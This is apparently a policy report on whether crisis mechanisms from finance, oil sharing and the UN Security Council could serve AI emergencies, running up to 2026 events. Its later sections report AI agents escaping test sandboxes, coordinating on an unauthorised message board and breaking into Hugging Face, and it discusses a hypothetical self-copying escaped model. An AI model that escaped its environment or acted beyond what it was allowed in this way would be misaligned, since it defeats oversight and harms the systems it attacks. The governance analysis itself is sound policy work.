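The Swiss doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence in the bank. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also did not want Switzerland to be the first country to try closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The government used emergency decrees to let the central bank lend more, because ordinary Swiss law did not yet provide for such public support. In April the lower house of parliament refused to approve the government's financial commitments. The vote had no effect because the commitments were already binding.

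The authorities also departed from the normal order in which investors bear losses. According to a speech republished by The Asian Banker, some Credit Suisse bondholders lost everything while shareholders kept part of their investment. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that FINMA had lacked a legal basis for writing off those bonds. FINMA appealed, and the case shows that a quick decision can lead to years of litigation.

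The FSB concluded in its review that its framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. Foreign regulators confirmed that they had been ready to support a bail-in. The conclusion is plausible, and having a fallback presumably gave the government more leverage with both banks. But the FSB was judging its own standard in consultation with the authorities involved, and nobody has yet tested a bail-in on a bank of this size. The plan may also be less useful than it appears if officials are reluctant to use it in a crisis.

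The review also found that countries needed a reliable source of public lending for a bank that has just gone through resolution, and that regulators needed to overcome legal obstacles to cross-border bail-ins, rehearse decisions and communicate better with countries outside the crisis management group. More than three years after Credit Suisse failed, an FSB review still found gaps in members' arrangements for public lending, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

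In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed mainly Credit Suisse's managers and credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis, but it criticised the flow of information within the Swiss government in 2022. Foreign regulators in the crisis management group may therefore have known more about the preparations than some Swiss ministers did.

The planners had also focused partly on the wrong banks. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of global banks, so American officials had little resolution planning to work from when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. They improvised a guarantee for all its depositors over a weekend. AI rules that cover only the largest models or companies could leave a similar gap.

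### Why it worked

Only six central banks had to agree on the rate cut of October 2008. If a hundred had been involved, somebody would probably have leaked the plan or asked for more time. The governors also knew each other well. They meet regularly in Basel, and the banks' joint statement referred to "continuous close consultation" during the crisis. Each bank had the legal power to do its part without asking a parliament, and the Federal Reserve could create the dollars it lent. Their interests mostly aligned, since a collapse in one country would have hurt the others.

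An AI emergency would meet some of these conditions better than others. Few countries have companies that build the most advanced models, so a small group of governments could cover most of these developers. Domestic power is a bigger problem, because a government without the necessary laws would be in the position of the US Treasury before Congress voted. A central bank can also create money on demand, but an AI body could not do the same with its scarce resource, which would be engineers who understand the affected system. Most of them would work for the system's developer.

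The interests of the United States and China may also diverge more in an AI emergency than they did in 2008. Neither country gained from a banking collapse, but one might gain from a long shutdown of the other's best models. They could still cooperate where both were clearly in danger, perhaps by acting in parallel, as China's central bank did when it cut interest rates in 2008.

A small club would also reproduce the unfairness of the swap lines. It would have more reason to help a country whose failure threatened its members than a poor country whose hospitals had stopped working. Finance deals with this through two systems, a fast one for a few countries and a slower one at the IMF that is open to nearly all. An AI arrangement might also need both.

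### AI as a source of financial shocks

The FSB's work on AI has so far consisted mainly of monitoring, warnings and recommendations. In October 2025 it sent the G20 a report on how to monitor the financial sector's use of AI and the weaknesses this creates (FSB, 2025). By June 2026 its concern had shifted towards the most capable models, which it warned could sharply increase the risk of cyberattacks. It also warned that rushed or badly made software fixes could add to the disruption. Faulty updates can cause disruption even without an attack, as in July 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers.

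On 31 August 2026 Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers about two dangers. One was a fall in the high prices of AI-related investments, which the FSB said borrowing by investors could make worse. The more immediate one was cyber risk. He told companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*) and warned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

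In October the Financial Stability Board published 12 recommended practices for financial companies that use AI, including human oversight and plans for managing dependence on outside AI suppliers. When its members met in Basel on 16 and 17 November, they were also worried about the rapid growth of debt to pay for AI investment, and they made AI a priority for 2027, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

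If AI investments collapsed and banks ran short of money, central banks could respond much as they did in 2008 and 2020, because loans relieve a shortage of money whatever its cause. But if an AI-assisted attack stopped payments at dozens of banks, loans could keep the banks solvent without repairing their systems. If the attack had also corrupted the banks' records, central banks might not know which banks to lend to.

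The FSB has been reviewing its crisis preparations since February 2026, under Andrea Enria, formerly the euro area's chief banking supervisor. The review is meant to cover every stage of a crisis and take account of new weaknesses in the financial system. In November the FSB's members agreed to link their crisis planning more closely to the risks they identify, and the next stage will examine whether the FSB's organisation suits that aim. The FSB can bring central banks and regulators together within hours, but in a cyber emergency the engineers who would have to make the repairs work for technology companies, which are not members.

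## The oil-sharing agreement of the International Energy Agency

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipping oil to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The rich importing countries could have shared the remaining oil through the OECD, but this required every member's consent, which they could not get. In November 1974 sixteen of them signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run it. Of all the arrangements states have made for a particular kind of emergency, this agreement comes closest to a power to order action. It sets a numerical threshold for emergency measures, allows the agency's staff to trigger them and binds governments to carry them out, but members have never activated its central mechanism.

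### How a supply loss becomes a duty

The treaty, reproduced in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, requires members to hold emergency reserves, originally equal to 60 days of their net oil imports and later 90. A country that imports a million barrels a day more than it exports therefore needs 90 million barrels. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, governments can own the oil, set up an agency to hold it or require companies to do so, and net exporters such as Canada and Norway don't have to hold reserves. Every member must also keep a plan ready for reducing consumption.

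The main trigger is a loss of supply equal to at least 7 per cent of the group's normal consumption. Each member must then cut its own consumption by 7 per cent, and members share the remaining oil by a formula. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the required cut is 10 per cent. A separate trigger protects any single member whose consumption falls by more than 7 per cent. That member bears the first 7 per cent itself, and the others make up the rest. An expected loss is enough to meet any of these thresholds.

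The IEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, decides whether a loss has reached one of these levels. It must consult oil companies but does not need any government's permission. After it reports a finding, a committee of senior officials has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report to the Governing Board, which consists of ministers or their delegates. The board has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. Members then have 15 days to carry out the measures, so the whole procedure takes at most 23 days.

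The measures go ahead unless a special majority of the board votes to stop them, a rule known as reversed voting. In the 2022 version of the treaty, 30 countries have three general votes each, plus extra votes based on how much oil they use. When the group as a whole is found to be short of oil, stopping the measures takes 68 of the 90 general votes, or 23 countries, which must also hold 60 per cent of the combined general and extra votes. Eight countries can keep the measures going even if the other 22 want to stop them. When only one member is short of oil, four countries can do so. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, too few to stop the measures or keep them going on its own.

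The same rule applies to ending the measures. When the secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the trigger, they stop unless a special majority votes to keep them. The board can also end them earlier by special majority. This is a better safeguard than WHO's, which lets the official who declared an emergency decide when it is over.

According to the second volume of the IEA's official history, the founders gave the staff so much power because they remembered the 1973 oil crisis. They wanted officials who did not represent any government to make a technical decision, which ministers could overrule only if most of them agreed. The decision still involves some judgement. In 1980 the executive director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that the system was meant for export cuts, wars and major natural disasters, but not for strikes or for shortages that would soon end.

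### A worked example

Suppose the group has only three members, which together use 10 million barrels of oil a day. Country A uses half of this and produces most of its own oil. Country B produces none. Foreign producers place an embargo on B, which loses a million barrels a day, a third of its supply. The group as a whole has lost 10 per cent of its supply, which sets off the 7 per cent trigger but not the 12 per cent one.

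Each country must cut consumption by 7 per cent, which brings the group's use down to 9.3 million barrels a day. Only 9 million are available, so the other 300,000 must come from reserves. The treaty divides that amount among members in proportion to the reserves each must hold, which are proportional to its net imports. B accounts for half of the group's net imports, so it must supply 150,000.

| Thousand barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
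|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Normal net imports | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Supply after the embargo | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Permitted consumption | 4,650 | 2,790 | 1,860 | 9,300 |
| Taken from own reserves | 100 | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| Sent to or received from others | −450 | +640 | −190 | 0 |

A and C together send B 640,000 barrels a day. This leaves B with 93 per cent of its normal consumption, the same share as A and C, which were not embargoed. An exporter that wanted to punish B would have to punish the whole group, which makes an embargo less attractive.

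The treaty has no penalties for a member that breaks its promises, but the formula partly makes up for this by calculating each country's share as if that country had cut its consumption and filled its reserves. If B had neglected its stockpile, it would still receive only 640,000 barrels and would have to do without the other 150,000.

The duties bind states, which must then get private companies to move the oil. Under the IEA's procedures, companies act first voluntarily, then at the agency's request, and finally, if necessary, on direct instructions from their governments. Some members passed laws for this in advance. A New Zealand statute, available on the Asia Pacific Energy Portal, lets the government proclaim a petroleum emergency when the country's obligations under the treaty require it. According to OpenJurist's *Part B*, American law allows rules for sharing oil abroad to take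 effect only once the IEA's sharing system is active.

### Why members never used it

The first real test came during the Iranian revolution, when Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978. In March 1979 the board expected a shortage of about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of members' consumption. This was below the trigger, but oil prices doubled that year and the economic damage was severe. The board asked members to cut their combined demand by 5 per cent, but the request was not binding and set no targets for individual countries. The IEA's history describes both features as weaknesses.

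In May 1979 Sweden, which was short of oil by more than 7 per cent, asked the agency to activate the single-country trigger. The board found too little support and told the secretariat to look into it. The staff attributed the shortage to a hard winter, price controls and technical problems with Soviet deliveries, among other things. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased. No other member had made such a request when the history appeared in 1994. Sweden's experience suggests that officials can avoid an unwelcome result even when the trigger is numerical.

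There were also doubts about whether the system would work. In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticised errors in the data, the lack of a comprehensive way to settle price disputes, and misleading figures for emergency stocks. It also noted that in most disruptions the United States would have to give up imports to other members. GAO's later audit, *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*, found progress on several of these problems but not all.

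Members meanwhile developed a method they preferred, the joint release of oil from their reserves. In the example above, lower consumption covers 700,000 of the million barrels lost, and reserves cover only 300,000. Releasing more oil from reserves avoids much of the rationing and may calm buyers before shortages appear. In 1984 the board adopted a procedure for joint releases after losses of any size. In 1995 it agreed that it would normally consider such a release first, even when a loss exceeded 7 per cent.

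The treaty's text did not change, but the new procedure requires governments to agree to act each time, which the founders had tried to avoid. Defenders of the procedure could reply that the old system remains available if governments fail to agree. Having that fallback may make agreement easier, though nobody can show that it has.

### Six joint releases

| Shock | Joint decision | Time from shock to decision | Oil offered |
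|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 17 January 1991 | 168 days | 2.5 million barrels a day |
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| Uprising in Libya, February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About four months | 60 million barrels |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 days | 62.7 million barrels |
| The same war | 1 April 2022 | 36 days | 120 million barrels |
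| War on Iran, 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

The long delays were partly deliberate. In 2011 members waited to see whether other producers would replace Libya's oil, and acted two weeks after OPEC, the exporters' organisation, failed to agree to raise output. In August 1990 the board judged that other supplies could make up for the lost Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil, and used the next five months to prepare.

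The 1991 release is the most useful of the six for anyone designing an AI body, because governments in effect gave one official a binding power for a single foreseeable event, knowing beforehand how much oil each would have to contribute. On 11 January, with war likely, the board approved a plan that set each country's contribution in barrels a day and authorised the executive director, Helga Steeg, to activate it if fighting broke out. She did so on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, after consulting governments by telephone. Countries had 15 days to make the oil available. The board reviewed the plan on 28 January and ended it on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped. France, Finland and Iceland took part although they were not members.

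Oil prices fell by about a third on the first day of the war. The IEA's own experts attributed the fall mostly to the early military success of the American-led coalition and partly to the plan. Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered, so the plan's effect on prices probably came more from the offer than from the oil sold.

The 2026 release responded to a much larger shock. The war almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which 20 million barrels a day had passed in 2025. The day after its executive director, Fatih Birol, convened an extraordinary meeting, the IEA (2026) announced that all 32 members had agreed to release 400 million barrels. According to AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions* (2026), Japan had decided not to wait for the formal decision, and an EU diplomat said that pressure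 for the release came mainly from Washington. The United States promised 172 million barrels. Oil prices still rose by nearly 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, because the release would replace only about 20 days of the lost supply.

Delivery was slow. Members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, but those in Europe and the Americas planned to start only at the end of March, according to an update from the IEA (2026). By May members had released about 164 million barrels, while Gulf producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). On 15 October the total released was about 330 million barrels, and the board agreed to speed up the rest, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The IEA's *How global oil supplies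 have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) put the cumulative loss at over 1.3 billion barrels and called the supply disruption the largest in history.

The loss may have been large enough to meet the treaty's trigger. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day, so losing 14 million is a cut of roughly 13 per cent. When better data are lacking, the IEA's rules assume that members lose oil in proportion to the world as a whole, which would put the group above both thresholds. The true figure for members may have been lower, because much of the Gulf's oil goes to Asian countries outside the IEA. The announcement of 11 March does not mention the trigger, and governments chose the voluntary method even though this crisis was the closest yet to the one the founders had feared.

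### What made binding duties acceptable

States accepted these duties partly because they could measure the trigger. Oil companies and governments already counted barrels, and the treaty obliged them to report the figures. There is no common unit for AI emergencies as different as an escaped model, a wave of cyberattacks and a failure of hospital software. Narrower triggers might work for some of these. Governments could count the hospitals or banks that had lost a service, and the escape of a model's weights is a yes-or-no event, although somebody has to notice it. But even a precise threshold can miss a loss that does great harm, as happened in 1979.

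Collecting the figures also required legal preparation. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, American oil companies could not safely give the IEA their confidential data until the US government had protected them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The IEA requested this protection on 9 August 1990 and received it on 17 August. European companies already had a standing exemption. AI developers might face the same problem if they had to pool information about a dangerous weakness, and eight days would be a long delay.

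A second reason was that members knew the limit on what the treaty could automatically require of them. Governments signing in 1974 could work out what a 7 or 10 per cent cut would mean for their drivers and factories, and any larger cut needed a special majority. If a government promised to obey orders to shut down AI systems, it would not know whether an order would concern a minor chatbot or the model that half its civil service relied on. An AI treaty could limit this risk by restricting orders to certain systems or to a few days.

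The stockpile made the duties cheaper to honour because members had already paid for the oil before the emergency. Countries could similarly set aside computing capacity for essential services, or agree in advance which engineers they would lend. But a reserve only helps with shortages. It would be useful if a major AI provider failed and disrupted hospitals, but would do little to stop an escaped model. Oil importers also usually have more time to respond, because a tanker from the Gulf takes weeks to reach Europe or America. A three-week procedure is tolerable for oil but would be far too slow for most AI emergencies.

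The IEA's membership would be the hardest condition for an AI body to reproduce. Only OECD countries could join, and nearly all the founders were oil importers who feared the same exporters. The IEA never needed authority over exporters such as Saudi Arabia or Iran, but an order to stop an advanced AI model would have to bind the country where the developer or the computers are, often the United States or China. Countries that depend on foreign models could more easily form their own group. They could promise to share computing capacity if a provider failed or cut one of them off, but they could not make anyone outside the group switch off a model.

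Even allies' interests can diverge over time. The United States joined the IEA as a large importer of fuel and has since become a major exporter. In the autumn of 2026, with diesel at record prices in many countries, President Trump warned that he might ban diesel exports unless other G7 countries put more on the market (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude oil and diesel, but it did not say whether this included oil that members had already promised in March (Hürriyet Daily News, *IEA*).

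## The UN Security Council and the proposed Emergency Platform

The UN Security Council can bind almost every country in the world on any subject it considers a threat to peace, whereas the oil agreement binds only the countries that joined it. Five of the Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. The Council can act in less than a day if the permanent members agree, but an objection from any one of them usually prevents it from acting.

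### From a finding to an order

The Security Council's emergency powers come from the UN Charter of 1945, mainly Chapter VII. Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring a crisis to the Council. The Charter requires Council members to keep a representative in New York at all times so that the Council can meet at any hour. The Council's response then has up to four steps.

1. Under Article 39 the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, explains that the Council must do this before it can adopt enforcement measures. It is the Council's equivalent of a declaration of emergency.
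2. Under Article 40 it may call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to stop things from getting worse while it considers what else to do.
3. Under Article 41 it may order measures short of force, including the interruption of trade and of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication".
4. Under Article 42 it may authorise military action if it thinks those measures would be inadequate.

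Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives this duty priority over their other treaties. In a resolution, states must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but what it "urges" or "calls upon" them to do is normally only a recommendation.

A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking it. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion and demanded a withdrawal, and four days later it banned nearly all trade with Iraq.

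The Council has few resources of its own. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops permanently at its disposal, but no state has ever signed the necessary agreement. The Council's measures can also be harder to end than to start, because unless a resolution has an expiry date, lifting them takes another vote, which any permanent member can veto. One permanent member can therefore keep a measure in place against the wishes of the rest, while under the oil agreement it takes eight countries together to prolong emergency measures in this way.

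### Four resolutions

| Resolution | Clock starts | Adopted | Delay | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1373, terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | 17 days | Binding duties on all states |
| 1540, weapons of mass destruction | US request, 23 September 2003 | 28 April 2004 | 7 months | Binding duties on all states |
| 2177, Ebola | WHO's declaration, 8 August 2014 | 18 September 2014 | 41 days | A finding of a threat, with recommendations |
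| 2532, COVID-19 | WHO's declaration, 30 January 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 153 days | A demand for ceasefires, of debatable legal force |

Resolution 1373 is the best example of what the Council can do quickly. It requires every state to freeze terrorists' money, make financing terrorism a crime and deny terrorists a safe haven. A 1999 treaty contained some of the same duties, but only four countries had ratified it by the time of the September 11 attacks in 2001. The Council imposed the duties on every state at an evening meeting that lasted about five minutes. The resolution does not define terrorism and has no end date, so it is still in force.

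Resolution 1540 requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, through criminal laws, border checks and export controls. No attack had taken place, so the resolution is a precedent for binding action against a danger that is only foreseen. The permanent members spent months negotiating it among themselves before showing other countries a text. India and other critics objected that the Council had no mandate to write general laws for the world. States had six months to report on what they had done, but after two years 62 of the UN's 191 members had still not submitted a first report.

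Both resolutions dealt with private groups that all five permanent members feared, and both mostly required other countries to adopt controls that the five already had or wanted. The Council has not shown that it can move this quickly when the burden falls on one of the five.

In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had said this of a disease. About 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which called on states to lift their travel restrictions and urged them to send help but did not oblige them to do either. The Secretary-General announced a UN emergency health mission at about the same time, and the General Assembly approved it the next day. The resolution's own effect is hard to isolate because, two days before the vote, President Obama had promised to send some 3,000 American troops.

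The Council handled COVID-19 worse. On 23 March 2020 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Council took 100 days to support him, mainly because China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO and the United States did not. President Trump had suspended the WHO's funding, and in May the United States rejected even an indirect reference to "specialised health agencies". The resolution passed on 1 July without mentioning the WHO. By then COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people, and some of the truces that followed Guterres's appeal had lapsed, including one by the ELN guerrillas in Colombia.

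### Whether an AI emergency would be a threat to the peace

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 1992 the Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could be one. In 1995 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called a threat to the peace more of a political concept than a legal one, but said the Council's discretion has limits. In practice, the Council can call almost anything a threat to the peace if nine members agree and no permanent member votes against.

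Terrorists using an AI system to make a biological weapon would easily count as a threat to international peace and security, and Resolution 1540 already obliges states to take precautions against part of that danger. An escaped model is a harder case because no state or armed group may be responsible for it. The Ebola resolution offers a precedent because the outbreak involved no hostile intent or breach of law. The same reasoning would cover a failure of AI providers that left hospitals in many countries without working systems.

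But permanent members can also refuse to treat a new subject as a matter of security. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and conflict that 12 of the 15 members supported. The Council seems never to have found a cyberattack to be a threat to the peace, although states have suffered serious ones for nearly twenty years. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 study from New York University, describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". It argues that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be traced, which is often not the case with AI. The study recommends that the Council clarify how AI relates to threats to peace. If members did this before an emergency, they would at least not have to start that debate during one.

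### What it could order, and who could stop it

In the earlier example, a model has copied itself onto rented servers in four countries. The Council could begin with provisional measures, such as calling on the four governments to suspend the accounts involved and preserve the records for 72 hours. Under Article 41 it could order all states to search the data centres in their territory, cut the network connections of any that host a copy, and stop payments to the accounts that rent the machines. The Charter's reference to telegraphs and "other means of communication" is broad enough for this. Article 42 would in theory allow the Council to authorise bombing a data centre.

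Governments would have to pass such orders on to private companies, an approach that has worked for financial sanctions. Since 1999 the Council has ordered states to freeze the assets of people on its sanctions lists, and banks carry out the freezes. Some governments have had laws for enforcing Council orders since the 1940s. But in 2010 the British Supreme Court struck down asset freezes that ministers had imposed under the United Nations Act of 1946, ruling that Parliament had not clearly given them so much power over individuals. A government that tried to switch off a company's servers might find the same gap in its law.

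The veto is the larger difficulty, because a permanent member can use it in Chapter VII votes even when that member is the source of the danger. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Together they hold most of what the Council might need to shut down, and either can veto an order to do so.

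This makes the Council nearly useless for restraining an American or Chinese AI programme, but it could still help a government that had lost control of a model to find it. If a model escaped from a Californian company, the United States might well ask the Council to require every other country to search for copies. China would have to let the resolution pass, and might do so if it believed the model also endangered China. The dispute over mentioning the WHO suggests that even a shared danger may not be enough to secure agreement.

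When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter, but its resolution is not binding. Under a procedure from 1950, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours, and no permanent member can block it. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly met three days later, and on 2 March, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not.

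### The Emergency Platform

Guterres wanted a way to respond to crises without the Council, and in September 2021 his report *Our Common Agenda* proposed an Emergency Platform. It would start automatically in any sufficiently large global crisis, whatever its type, and bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and civil society. A March 2023 UN policy brief described it as "a set of protocols that could be activated when needed" rather than a standing body. Kosolapova, writing for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, explained that the platform was meant to use the UN's power to convene.

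The trigger was a "complex global shock", meaning an event with severe consequences for a significant proportion of the world's population and knock-on effects in several sectors. Examples in the brief included pandemics, accidents with biological agents, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen events. Unlike the oil agreement, the proposal set no numerical threshold. The Secretary-General would decide when to convene the platform, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and the countries most affected. It would run for a limited period, which he could extend. Participants would promise money or action, but the platform could not give orders.

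By this definition, a failure of the main AI providers that disrupted banks and hospitals worldwide would have qualified. The escaped model probably would not have qualified in its first hours, because the definition depends on consequences and the model might not have caused any yet.

Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform, but governments did not grant it. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, does not contain the words "Emergency Platform". Under its *Action 54(a)*, the Secretary-General is instead to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks. He must do so "within existing authorities", in consultation with member states, and without duplicating the work of the UN's main organs or of agencies that already handle emergencies.

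These qualifications seem to reflect governments' objections. Governments evidently did not want an official to gain a new power that he could use without asking them, and they wanted to protect the Security Council, the humanitarian agencies and the WHO from a competitor. The Pact also refers to national ownership and consent, and specifies that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, had predicted that an agreement would leave three problems unsolved: who could trigger a platform and how, who would pay, and the poor state of relations between governments.

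The objections have some merit. "Complex global shock" is vague, and a Secretary-General who alone decides what counts as one could put himself at the centre of almost any crisis. But the proposal would only have let him call a meeting and ask for help, and he can already do much of that. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without any new authority. His main loss in 2024 was the protocol, an agreed procedure that would have spared him from improvising.

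The follow-up has been modest. An internal UN task team was in place by April 2025, and by the end of June it had written a short paper that listed existing mechanisms and defined concepts. Consultations with governments were due in the last quarter of the year.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council has discussed AI for several years without ordering anything. Britain organised the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025. On 23 September 2026, France convened the first briefing to focus on the safety of the most capable systems, including the possible loss of human control.

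The members had several incidents involving AI agents to discuss. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environments in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

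All four invited speakers asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for "a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism", according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and nuclear plants. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised what the three company heads proposed. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and engineers to share information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted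 companies to have to share the full record of what their agents had done.

None of the three executives seems to have asked for a body that could declare an emergency or order a shutdown. They asked for notification, the power that requires states to give up the least. Altman's secure channels would also address the risk that publicly reporting a weakness may help attackers. Two of the three run companies whose models had caused some of the incidents, and an international duty to report would fall on them.

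The permanent members disagreed about whether the UN should do anything. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put common safety standards at the centre of the G20 when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026).

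China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus. Given the American and Russian positions, a standing Council body for AI emergencies is very unlikely for now. The Center on International Cooperation had reached the same conclusion about any new Council body for AI and recommended regular briefings and better use of existing tools instead.

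A sudden disaster could change these positions, as the 2001 attacks changed positions on terrorism. The United States also objects to global governance, but not to every kind of warning. In the same week, the US Treasury secretary confirmed that the United States had discussed a notification mechanism with China.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, and neither has an emergency role. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses evidence and publishes reports but cannot set or enforce rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments and other participants, where the panel presents its annual report. Min (2025) compared the Dialogue to the UN's yearly climate conferences in *UN leaders are concerned about AI's potential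 harms*.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, and the next session was not due until 2027. The panel can work faster. In September it published an account of how the agents had escaped, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. Two months is quick for a scientific body of 40 people from every region, and an account from outside OpenAI is valuable for working out what went wrong, but it comes too late to help a government decide which servers to disconnect.

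The panel could take on a slightly larger role without becoming an emergency body. Its members could agree in advance on how to give the Secretary-General a first opinion within a day or two on what a system can do and how sure they are that it is out of control. Article 99 of the Charter already lets him bring a threat to the Council, and he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats shortly before the September meeting. A scientific opinion would make it harder for Council members to dismiss his warning as alarmism, though the panel would depend on the developer or the developer's government for nearly all its facts.

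## What states have agreed on AI incidents so far

The United States opposes new UN bodies for AI, but in September 2026 it agreed with China that the two governments should warn each other about serious AI incidents. This seems to be the only agreement between states specifically for urgent warnings about advanced AI. It covers notification but none of the other emergency powers, and the two governments have published very little about how it would work.

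### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described the September talks as the first official ones between the two countries devoted entirely to AI since President Trump returned to office. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York over the weekend of 19 and 20 September. That Sunday, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI".

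President Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week. The administration published the results late on Friday 25 September in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The results included a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The next day both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

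The administration was careful to limit what it had agreed to. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The details also seem to have been unsettled. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as one Washington had yet to propose.

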